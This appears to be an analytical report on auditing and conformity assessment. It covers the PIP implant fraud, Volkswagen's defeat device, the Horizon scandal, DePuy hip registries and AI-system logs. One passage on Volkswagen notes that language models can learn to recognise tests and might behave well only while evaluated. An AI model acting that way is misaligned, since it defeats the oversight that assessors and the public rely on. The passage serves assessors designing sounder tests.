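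Auditors adopt AI mainly because they are short of time. Medical-device files have become more complex, and notified bodies face a backlog. Erik Vollebregt, the lawyer who chaired the panel, said he could tell when auditors had started using AI because their questions became more polished and more numerous. He also knew of at least three authorities working on AI for market surveillance.

UKAS and DAkkS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), a bulletin from the British and German accreditation bodies, requires stronger safeguards the more an assessor relies on an AI system. Translating technical documentation counts as part of the assessment because a mistranslation could change the result, whereas translating office emails is administrative work. A system used in the evaluation needs validation, and staff need training against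 automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Assessors must tell their accreditation body what the system does, what data it uses and how far they rely on it. They may not delegate the final decision on conformity to AI.

Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD told the panel that people must base their decisions on the actual documents, not an AI's summary. That is a good safeguard for a technical file, which a person can read. Even a completeness check can go wrong. The manufacturer will object if IDAS wrongly reports that a test report is missing, but if IDAS lists a missing report as present, only a person who opens the file will notice.

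An assessor can't follow Fischer's rule literally with a log of forty million entries, because a tool has to select or summarise the entries. One way to test that tool is to insert a few hundred known faults into a copy of the log and count how many the tool reports.

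## What did the medical-device notified-body scandals show?

The best-documented failure of a notified body involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. For more than seven years, PIP filled implants with a cheap, unapproved gel while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited it and renewed its certificates. PIP's purchase records could have exposed the fraud as early as 2004. Journalists have also tested notified bodies undercover, using a fictitious hip implant and a fictitious vaginal mesh, though these tests proved less than some of the coverage suggested.

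### How PIP hid the gel

PIP began selling silicone-gel implants in April 2001. Their approved design used a medical gel from NuSil, an American supplier. A criminal investigation established that PIP used a different gel from October 2002 onward, and France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, relied on that finding in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). Medical Xpress (2015) described the substitute as cheaper, industrial-grade silicone.

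PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computerised purchasing records. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company also gave auditors batch files and manufacturing instructions for the approved gel. The unapproved gel itself was harder to disguise, so employees hid it before each audit. The French courts found that they hid it only once they knew auditors were coming.

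TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants to its highest risk class, PIP also had to submit its implant design for examination. PIP submitted the design on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland issued a certificate 19 days later.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as *Schmitt*, records eight visits by TÜV Rheinland between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reports 13 checks in total from October 1997 to January 2010, none of which found a breach. TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants. It has also pointed to the 10,000 pages of PIP documents it reviewed, according to Clinica's *10,000 pages of PIP docs and more than a dozen on-site audits*.

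Announced audits were normal at the time. Australia's medical-device regulator, the TGA, also gave PIP notice of a full audit in about 2003. The French authorities had inspected the company in June 2001, before the fraud began. They found many discrepancies but accepted PIP's answers and the sample test results, and did not return until 2010.

### What the purchase records would have shown

PIP did not falsify its records of purchases from NuSil. The records showed that purchases fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it. At an illustrative 300 grams per implant, PIP would have needed six tonnes of the gel that year.

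An auditor can make this comparison with a simple formula:

gel used = opening stock + purchases − closing stock

The result should roughly match the number of implants multiplied by the gel in each, allowing for waste. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) summarises a ruling that this check would have revealed an obvious mismatch over several years. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

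TÜV Rheinland argued that the check was much harder than it sounds. Its auditors would have had to pick out one NuSil product among many raw materials, separate the silicone-gel implants from PIP's other products, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Those difficulties would explain why an auditor missed a 10% shortfall. But in 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel, so the only innocent explanation was a very large stock, which an auditor could have asked to see.

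TÜV Rheinland's auditors also had a chance to find the evidence. They checked PIP's purchasing department in audits from November 2004 to February 2009, and some told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

It is less certain that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud. In December 2011, a minister requested an account from AFSSAPS, France's health-products agency. In that account, *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020), the agency saw no obvious reason to think a surprise visit would have worked, because the fraud was so elaborate. The Aix court later concluded that such a visit would necessarily have exposed the fraud. The court had better evidence because it could draw on the criminal investigation into what employees did before audits, but "necessarily" is a strong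 word for a visit that never happened. AFSSAPS still recommended more unannounced inspections, each including a comparison of raw materials with finished products.

### How the fraud came out

Warnings from surgeons and an informant led to the discovery. AFSSAPS counted these reports on PIP implants from health professionals:

| Period | Reports | Reports of rupture |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 30 | 10 |
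| 2004–2006 | 27 | 13 |
| 2007 | 8 | 6 |
| 2008 | 34 | 21 |
| 2009 | 41 | 29 |

AFSSAPS did not analyse the 2008 reports until mid-2009, when it had the sales figures it needed to calculate a rupture rate, although the increase in 2008 looks obvious now. By its calculation, PIP's rupture rate had remained similar to those of other manufacturers until 2009. Meanwhile, one surgeon wrote to the agency repeatedly and received no reply.

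AFSSAPS summoned PIP in late 2009, and the company gave inconsistent answers. The agency's inspectors discovered the fraud when they visited PIP's premises in March 2010, and the agency suspended the implants on 29 March. Between then and December 2011 it received 11 times as many incident reports as in the previous nine years, many of them about ruptures from 2008 and 2009. The earlier numbers, which everyone had relied on, were low partly because doctors had not reported what they saw.

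Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that nearly a million PIP implants were sold between 2001 and 2010. Medical Xpress' *German firm on trial over faulty French breast implants* (2013) put the number of recipients worldwide at more than 400,000. About 30,000 were in France, and more than 18,000 of those had their implants removed by 2018. Tests showed that the gel irritated tissue and that its composition varied between batches. French cancer experts found no evidence at the time that PIP implants carried a higher cancer risk than other implants.

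### The *Schmitt* judgment

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. Two German courts rejected her claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU Court what the 1993 medical-device directive required of a notified body.

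The EU Court held that a notified body had no general duty to inspect devices, examine a manufacturer's business records or visit unannounced. The directive gave it the power to do so and some discretion over when. But a notified body had a duty to be alert, and "in the face of evidence" that a device might not comply, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations.

The judges also held that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect patients. But the directive did not determine whether a patient could claim compensation from a notified body that failed in its duties, so that depended on national law.

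The duty to be alert is weak because the evidence that should have alerted TÜV Rheinland was in business records it had no general duty to examine. The judgment does not settle whether a notified body must act only on what it knows or also on what it should have noticed, and a lot of money depended on the answer.

### French and German courts disagree

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV Rheinland liable |
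| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV Rheinland not at fault |
| June 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | Claim dismissed |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling quashed and case sent to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, other claimants | TÜV Rheinland liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV Rheinland liable for part of the period |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Aix finding of fault upheld, damages sent to Lyon |
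| September 2023 | Darmstadt regional court | Last German claim dismissed |

In Germany, TÜV Rheinland won every case. TÜV Rheinland's press release *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 decisions in the company's favour and reports that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims. The appeal court in Schmitt's case reasoned mainly that the contract between PIP and its certifier did not extend to patients, and that regular announced visits were enough as long as nobody suspected improper production.

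French courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability. The Aix court cleared the company in 2015, after it had paid €5.8 million in provisional compensation, which the women then faced having to return. The Cour de cassation quashed that ruling, and the case went to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reported that the Paris court limited the company's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010. TÜV Rheinland objected that this decision contradicted both *Schmitt* and a January 2021 ruling by the Versailles appeal court.

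The Aix court had meanwhile admitted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional €3,000 for each, about €40 million in total. It rejected claims from another 6,205 women because their documents did not show that they had the certified model.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding of fault. It reasoned that a year without gel purchases was an "obvious anomaly" in records the auditors admitted checking, and that this sign of non-compliance should have led to an unannounced visit. TÜV Rheinland had argued that only facts it actually knew could trigger the duty to investigate. The court did not rule directly on that argument, but its reasoning covers signs that competent auditors should have noticed.

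The court quashed the award of damages because the Aix judges had contradicted themselves. They had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have detected it in November 2004. The court sent that question to the Lyon appeal court, whose ruling either side could appeal. The Cour de cassation also quashed part of the Paris ruling the same day, in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023).

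The courts may have disagreed partly because they had different facts before them. The German court told the EU Court that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records, while the French courts had statements from auditors who had checked the purchasing department. If so, a notified body that never inspects a manufacturer's records could be in a safer legal position than one that inspects them and misses the problem.

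TÜV Rheinland's defence should still be taken seriously. PIP lied to it, and the French criminal courts recognised it as a victim when they convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and other managers. AFSSAPS, which had far more legal power, also missed the fraud for years. TÜV Rheinland told the Cour de cassation that PIP's rupture rate had stayed around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers, and that incident reports went to the authorities, not to notified bodies. All this makes it understandable that TÜV Rheinland did not suspect the implants. But a victim of fraud can also be negligent, and none of this explains why auditors who looked at the purchasing records did not notice that the main ingredient was missing.

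### The hip that did not exist

In 2012 reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as a Chinese company with a metal-on-metal hip implant. They modelled it on a DePuy implant that hip-registry data had already helped to discredit. Their file on the invented implant described serious flaws.

Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a specialist news site, reported that undercover reporters approached 14 notified bodies and that only four raised concerns. The reporters submitted a full application, with payment, to a notified body in Slovakia. According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, that body and one in the Czech Republic provisionally approved the hip implant. A representative of the Czech body told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. The Czech body also adjusted its fee according to whether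 the product passed, although the directive prohibited pay that depended on an inspection's result.

Other organisations offered commercial help. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, described a meeting in Seoul with a firm that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. Its staff promised a competitive fee and told the reporters, "We only focus on how to help our clients." Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reported allegations that an SGS executive in Budapest explained how to market the Chinese hip as European, and that EVPU, another notified body, suggested using a British representative and a label that gave the United States as the country of manufacture.

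The Hungarian authorities investigated the criticism of their notified bodies and rejected it. According to the Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, the bodies knew about the risks of such implants and gave the reporters only lawful information. It said they had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, because they had too little data on the device. The ministry had an interest in defending Hungary's notified bodies, but its account is compatible with the reporters' findings, since the reporters did not obtain a final certificate anywhere.

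The hip test is therefore good evidence of how some notified bodies competed for customers, but weaker evidence that the hip would have reached patients, because the reporters ended the test before anyone could ask to inspect a factory.

### The mandarin net

In the other test, Jet Schouten, a journalist on the Dutch consumer programme *Radar*, bought a net bag of mandarins, cut up the bag and photographed it as a new vaginal mesh. Surgeons use such meshes to support organs that have slipped out of place. The test is often linked to the Implant Files, an international investigation published in 2018, but Radar's *Reactie* dates the broadcast to 1 December 2014.

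ICIJ (2019), the journalists' consortium behind the Implant Files, reported that three notified bodies reviewed the application and raised no safety concerns, even though, according to the file, the mesh would permanently injure 30% of the women who received it. Schouten, interviewed in *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed five years after* (Molina Acosta, 2023), recalled the response as "we don't see any problems if you want to sell this device".

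TÜV Austria, a separate company from TÜV Rheinland, disputed this account. It replied that it had found flaws in the file and discussed them in the conversation that *Radar* filmed, but that the programme had left them out. It said it had charged only for a first review of the documents. A full assessment, which the fictitious company never ordered, would have taken at least 80 hours, plus the time of outside experts. The British notified body BSI complained that the programme had cut a three-day training course to less than three minutes of misleading footage.

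The French industry association SNITEM also objected after some reports gave the impression that the net had received a CE marking. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Polémique sur les DM* reported that SNITEM insisted the net had not received one and that the project would have failed within five minutes of the first audit. ICIJ acknowledged that formal approval would have required proof of a factory.

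The notified bodies are right that nobody approved a fruit bag. But a factory inspection and a review of the file check different things. A real company with a real factory could submit the same injury rate, and an assessor should catch it when reviewing the file. If ICIJ's account is correct, three reviewers were given that figure and did not object. TÜV Austria's reply casts doubt on at least one of the three cases, and only the unedited recording could resolve that doubt.

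### The reforms

In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. At least two auditors were to test recently made devices and check that the manufacturer had bought enough critical raw materials to account for its output. The recommendation was not binding, but SNITEM, the French medical-device trade association, described unannounced audits as systematic by 2018.

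A binding regulation from the same month introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states had to take part in assessing a body before its national authority could designate it. Previously, each member state had designated and supervised its own notified bodies. The change made it harder for a lenient authority to approve a weak body that could then certify products for the whole EU.

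The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 made these practices permanent and required every notified body to apply for a new designation. It also addressed several faults that the scandals had exposed:

- **Unannounced audits** must take place at least once every five years, and auditors must test samples.
- **For the highest-risk devices**, surveillance must include, where appropriate, a check that quantities of materials match the number of finished devices.
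- **A lead auditor** should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
- **A manufacturer** may not apply to several notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals.

The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body. In 2019, a member of the Dutch lower house proposed a public notified body (Tweede Kamer record), partly because the existing ones were short of capacity.

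The shortage of notified bodies became severe. About 70 of them handled medical devices in 2012, according to Fierce Biotech. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that the first designation under the new regulations came only on 21 January 2019, and by 2025 about 50 bodies were designated under them. The number fell partly because assessment became stricter, but also because some bodies merged or left the market and British ones lost their status after Brexit. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the MDR, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class, to move to the new rules.

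The benefits of the reforms are harder to measure than the delays, because nobody can count the frauds that unannounced audits deter. Outsiders may also have less information than before. Schouten told Molina Acosta that the new rules had made it harder to obtain documents about faulty devices from authorities. When a judge ordered the Dutch government to release some to her, it paid a fine instead.

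The Commission's December 2025 proposal would relax parts of the system. It would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews, make routine surveillance audits less frequent and reserve unannounced audits mainly for cases where the notified body has a specific reason. The last change would bring the law closer to *Schmitt*, where a notified body's duty to investigate further began when there was a sign that something was wrong. PIP is a good argument against this change, because the auditors had already overlooked the file that contained the clearest sign. However, unannounced audits are expensive, and manufacturers say the current rules keep useful devices off the market.

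### Missing records, unread records and incentives

Missing records played a limited part in the PIP fraud. PIP deleted records of its purchases of unapproved gel, and surgeons failed to report many ruptures, so the authorities underestimated the danger. However, the batch files that TÜV Rheinland received were complete but false, and asking for more of them would only have produced more false paperwork.

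The decisive failure was that nobody compared the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made, though both figures were accurate. PIP kept the purchase records to run its business and pay its supplier, which had matching records, so they were harder to fake than documents written for an auditor. AFSSAPS left a surgeon's letters unread. The injury rate in the mandarin test may also have gone unread, though TÜV Austria's objection makes this less certain.

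The hip test provides the best evidence about incentives, because staff themselves said whom they wanted to please. The evidence from the PIP case is weaker. TÜV Rheinland depended on PIP for its fee, but the French courts found negligence, not a favour to a customer. An auditor with no financial interest could have made the same mistake, since AFSSAPS had no such interest and still left the letters unanswered.

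A runtime log, like PIP's batch files, comes from the company being assessed. A notified body could compare a face-recognition system's log with the railway's count of alerts, which the provider does not control. The AI Act lets the body ask for such evidence, but its rules on surveillance audits do not require the comparison or an unannounced visit.

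## When have recorded data misled authorities, and when have they exposed a failure?

PIP's auditors had accurate purchase figures but failed to compare them with production. In three other cases, the data matter more than the certifier. Volkswagen's diesel cars produced clean laboratory results because their software detected the test. In the UK, the Post Office relied on accounting records that were sometimes wrong when it prosecuted people who ran its branches. Hip operation registries exposed a faulty DePuy implant that already carried the CE marking, but DePuy kept selling it for about three years after the first warning.

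### How Volkswagen's cars passed the test

In an emissions laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a published schedule of speeds, and the driver hardly moves the steering wheel. Volkswagen's engine software checked the steering position, speed, running time and air pressure for the pattern of such a test. When it found the pattern, it ran the full emission controls. In normal driving it reduced them, which reduced wear on the soot filter and, in some of the cars, used less of the urea fluid that cleaned the exhaust.

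DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports Volkswagen's admission that three generations of its engines had a second calibration meant only for certification tests. US law bans such software as a "defeat device". The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides (NOx) on the road. The laboratories had correctly measured emissions in a mode that customers almost never drove in.

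The cars also carried on-board diagnostics, which monitor the emission controls and turn on a warning light if something fails. The diagnostics showed no problem either, and US regulators had to investigate why. They probably missed the problem because they mostly check whether parts work as the engine controller commands. The controller commanded weaker exhaust cleaning and the parts worked as commanded, so there was no fault to record. An AI system's log could miss failures in the same way if it recorded whether each component ran correctly but not whether the result was right.

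### Three cars on Californian roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired a centre at West Virginia University for the project that exposed Volkswagen's fraud. The ICCT wanted to show EU legislators that diesels could meet strict American limits, as Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the centre's engineers on the project, explains in a presentation, and the team found the fraud without looking for it. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000, roughly a third of the budget they had proposed.

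In spring 2013 Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment that measures exhaust gases on the road. They drove the cars on set routes through Californian cities, hills and motorways. One car also covered nearly 4,000 km, mostly on motorways between California and Washington State, according to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* California's regulator tested two of the cars in its own laboratory.

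| Car | In the laboratory | On the road, as a multiple of the NOx limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Within the limit | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | Within the limit | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | Not tested there | Generally within the limit, except on hilly routes |

*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) gives the multiples for the two Volkswagens. The limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre, so the Jetta emitted between 0.6 and 1.5 grams per kilometre. The BMW showed that a diesel car could stay close to the limit on the same roads, which made it harder to blame the equipment or the routes for the Volkswagens' high emissions.

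The study tested only three cars and did not establish why the results differed. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and in December 2014 announced a voluntary recall to update the software. California's engineers then tested updated cars and still found too much NOx. In one experiment they ran part of the standard laboratory cycle repeatedly, and emissions rose as the test went on. Volkswagen admitted the defeat device on 3 September 2015, sixteen months after the university delivered its report and only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models.

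### What Europe changed

The European data were less dramatic but covered more manufacturers. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 modern diesels, totalling more than 140 hours of driving, and found average road emissions of about seven times the EU limit. Much of that data came from members of a Commission working group that was already preparing road tests for type approval. The Commission's own research centre had reported in 2011 that diesels emitted two to four times the limit over whole routes. European authorities therefore had evidence years before the scandal that diesel emissions on the road far exceeded the limit. That evidence did not reveal the American defeat device, and it did not by itself prove that anybody was cheating.

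Road tests became binding for new types of car in September 2017. A driver takes the car onto ordinary roads for 90 to 120 minutes with portable measuring equipment on board. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. Legislators justified the margin by the uncertainty of the equipment and the difficulty of redesigning cars quickly. Types approved since September 2023 may emit up to 1.1 times the laboratory limit, or 88 milligrams.

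The EU also added checks on cars already in use. Approval authorities must test a sample each year, and independent laboratories may run such tests too. Separate market surveillance rules require each member state to carry out at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the previous year, with a minimum of five. Some of those tests must cover emissions. The Commission can test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

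A manufacturer could still tune a car for the temperatures and driving styles that the road test allows. But software that detects a test on an unpublished route would be much harder to write. The later checks also find cars whose controls wear out. The AI Act lets authorities test systems after sale but sets no comparable quota.

### AI systems that can tell a test from real use

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the code that recognized an emissions test, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to tell the two apart, and warned that testing before release could therefore miss dangerous capabilities.

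An assessor has reason to ask whether a CV-screening tool built on a large language model marks applicants fairly only while it is being tested. A log of the test cannot show whether it does, because the log can be complete and accurate, as the laboratory's NOx readings were, and still describe behaviour that stops when the test ends. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, though, and a simple scoring program may have no means of recognising one.

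Logs from ordinary use help more. An assessor could replay real applications from the log, with names removed, as test cases. These would be harder for the system to recognise as tests than questions written for an evaluation. The assessor could also compare the spread of scores in the test with the spread in ordinary use. A difference would need explaining, although it might only mean that different people had applied.

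### Horizon and the missing money

Horizon is an accounting system that the UK's Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Fujitsu supplied it. Independent sub-postmasters ran most branches and had to account for the cash. Horizon calculated how much a branch should hold:

expected cash = opening cash + receipts − payments

At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. A similar check would have exposed PIP, but it would have compared figures from two separate, reliable sources, whereas here one figure came from the software whose accuracy was in doubt. A gap could mean theft, a mistake at the counter or an error in Horizon, but the Post Office usually ruled out a software error.

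The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters repay the money, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Some sub-postmasters signed accounts they knew were wrong because they could not otherwise open for business the next day. The Post Office and other prosecutors obtained more than 900 convictions in cases that involved Horizon data.

With Horizon, an accurate cash count could still lead to a false accusation. In 2015 a worker at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not move on, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The system now expected £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu later traced 112 such duplicates over about five years. The transaction record alone would have shown four deliveries, each with a time and a user's name.

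### The 2019 judgment

Alan Bates and more than 500 other claimants sued the Post Office. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause apparent shortfalls and had done so many times. The *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists each fault and the years in which it affected branches.

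According to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), the judge found that Horizon was "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010, slightly more robust for some years after that, and more robust again from 2017. The later improvements did not help anyone convicted in 2006. A note prepared for the Post Office, which the public inquiry later published as *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), treated the finding about the current system as positive but conceded defeat "on virtually every point" otherwise.

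The court also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, some of these changes could look as though somebody at the branch had made them. The Post Office had denied for years that such remote access was possible. The main assumption behind the prosecutions was that sub-postmasters had made the entries under their names. Because of remote access, this could no longer be assumed, though the access doesn't prove that Fujitsu caused any particular shortfall.

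Fujitsu's engineers also kept a log of known errors, with symptoms and workarounds, which could have helped the defence. In the civil case, the Post Office at first questioned whether this log existed and resisted disclosing it. The log was probably the most valuable document for explaining a shortfall, but the people accused of causing the shortfalls did not know about it.

In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and held that the Post Office had failed in its duties as a prosecutor to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

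### The presumption that computers work

English criminal law made it easy to rely on Horizon. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required whoever presented computer evidence to show that the computer was operating properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from April 2000, just as Horizon was spreading through the branches. Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that the repeal revived an older case-law presumption, under which a defendant has to show that the computer was not working correctly.

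The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended the repeal because section 69 was cumbersome and because the Commission believed most computer errors were either obvious or caused by wrong data entry. The fault at Dalmellington was not obvious to the person at the counter, although the Commission's belief is plausible for faults such as a broken printer.

In principle the defendant can rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system, which the other side usually controls. The defendant often can't show grounds for demanding the error log without first seeing what it contains.

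Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice sought views from January to April 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed restoring the old rule through the Victims and Courts Bill. In reply, the minister accepted that the presumption could be an enormous obstacle for defendants, but warned that reversing it for every computer could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, since text messages, emails and driving-licence printouts are all computer evidence (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026).

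Her objection is good against section 69 as it stood but weaker against a narrower rule for cases that rest mainly on one complex system, and she said she could see a different case for that. By March the peers had redrafted their amendment, and the government was planning to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, welcomed the progress but complained that the plan would leave the presumption in place, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reports. The bill became law on 29 April 2026. The *Minutes* (2026) of the 12 June meeting of the committee that writes the rules list no item on computer evidence.

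The presumption does not apply to a conformity assessment under the AI Act, where the provider must demonstrate compliance. But Horizon is relevant to any log used to distinguish a machine's mistakes from a person's. Suppose the corrosion monitor's provider blames an operator because the log records that she dismissed a warning. She may have no copy of the software, no list of known faults and no way to show that the warning never reached her screen. An authority would repeat the Post Office's error if it accepted the entry without checking how the system generates it.

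### The hip that the registries caught

In 2003 DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, began selling the ASR, the hip implant that the undercover reporters later copied. The resurfacing version put a metal cap on the top of the thigh bone, while the ASR XL replaced the whole joint. Both versions had metal surfaces that rubbed against each other, and wear could release metal particles that damaged nearby tissue. DePuy sold the ASR in Europe with a CE marking, and surgeons implanted about 93,000 ASR devices worldwide.

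Hospitals report every hip operation to a joint registry, including the exact model of implant. If a patient later needs a revision, an operation to replace part of the implant, the hospital that does it reports that too, and the registry's staff match it to the first operation. The staff therefore know how many people received each model and how many of those implants failed. Unlike a manufacturer's complaints file, the registry doesn't depend on a hospital suspecting the implant or deciding that the case is worth reporting as an incident.

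Australia's registry identified the resurfacing version as having a higher than expected revision rate in 2007, and the ASR XL in 2008. Its five-year figures, published later, show how large the difference was:

| Implant | Revised within five years | Other implants of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| ASR resurfacing | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| ASR XL | 9.3% | 3.4% |

DePuy withdrew the ASR hip implant in Australia in December 2009, citing falling demand, but kept selling it elsewhere. In August 2010 it recalled the ASR worldwide after data from the registry for England and Wales showed that surgeons had revised about 12% of the resurfacing implants and 13% of the ASR XLs within five years. The British benchmark at the time allowed at most 10% within ten years. Many patients had received the implant after the first Australian warning.

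Some delay was unavoidable, because registry staff have to wait for more operations or more years of data before they can be confident that a high revision rate isn't due to chance. Suppose 2% of comparable hips need revision within two years, so that 300 hips should lead to about six revisions. If a new model has twelve, its rate is double the normal one, but a sound model would have twelve or more by chance about 2% of the time. In a registry that compares a hundred such models, about two sound ones would look that bad.

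DePuy's more specific defence was that surgeons had positioned the cup badly. Position did affect wear, and a registry that records operations and revisions cannot easily show whether an implant is bad or just difficult to position. The distinction hardly matters to patients. If a model fails nearly three times as often as others when ordinary surgeons implant it, it is unsafe in ordinary use, even if its designers can implant it successfully. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that works well only when its users follow the instructions perfectly.

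Revision rates also understate harm, because a patient in pain who decides against another operation counts as a success.

### Who held the record, and who had to look?

| | Volkswagen | Horizon | DePuy ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controlled the record** | The manufacturer's software decided what the laboratory could measure | Fujitsu and the Post Office | Registries independent of the manufacturer |
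| **Independent measurement** | Road tests by a university | Cash counts, and some records held by banks and customers | The registries' own data |
| **Duty to look** | Authorities tested in the laboratory; nobody had to test on the road | The Post Office, as prosecutor, had to investigate | Registry staff analysed every model, but could not withdraw one |
| **From first warning to action** | Report in May 2014, admission in September 2015 | Complaints from about 2000, judgment in 2019 | Australian warning in 2007, worldwide recall in 2010 |

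Independent measurement seems to matter more than the amount of data. Horizon held millions of detailed entries, while the university fitted its equipment to only three cars. But independence is not enough if the people in charge dismiss the result. Each sub-postmaster's cash count was a measurement that disagreed with Horizon, and it did not help them while the organisation judging them preferred its own record. The registries also had a routine. Their staff compared every hip model with the others, so they checked the ASR without first needing a suspicion, a lawsuit or a research grant.

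They still could not take the implant off the market, which in Europe only the manufacturer or an authority could do. Three years passed between the first warning and the recall, which shows that publishing a figure achieves little unless a threshold forces someone to respond. The trend reports in today's medical-device rules only partly address this, because the manufacturer still counts the incidents.

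A public body could create something close to a registry for some AI systems. For example, it could link hospitals' stroke diagnoses to the software that read the scans and compare products every year. The AI Act does not require this. Its EU database of high-risk systems contains information about the systems and their providers, but not outcomes for the people they affect.

A registry would not work for CV screening because it would lack outcomes for rejected applicants. The nearest equivalent to a road test would be for an authority to send real employers pairs of applications that differ only in age or sex, and compare the screening tool's scores. Researchers have used such pairs for decades to detect discrimination by human recruiters. The tool would receive them through the same channel as any other application, so it would have little to distinguish them by. EU market surveillance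 law already lets authorities obtain products under a cover identity, but it is unclear whether that extends to fictitious job applicants.

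## How can an outsider tell that a log is complete and unaltered?

An authority investigating an AI system will often have only the log that the provider's own software wrote. Article 12 of the AI Act does not require any protection against alteration, but a provider can add some. Cryptography protects only part of what an investigator needs, because a trustworthy log has four separate properties:

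- **Integrity:** nobody has changed the log since the system wrote it.
- **Completeness:** the log contains every event that it should.
- **Authenticity:** the log comes from the system or organisation it names.
- **Truth:** the events happened as the entries describe.

A log can have some of these properties without the others. Horizon's record of the cash delivery at Dalmellington could have been unaltered, authentic and complete, and still have been wrong by £24,000. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that financial auditors already make part of this distinction, because they test separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded.

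### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, its hash. With a modern function such as SHA-256, changing one letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

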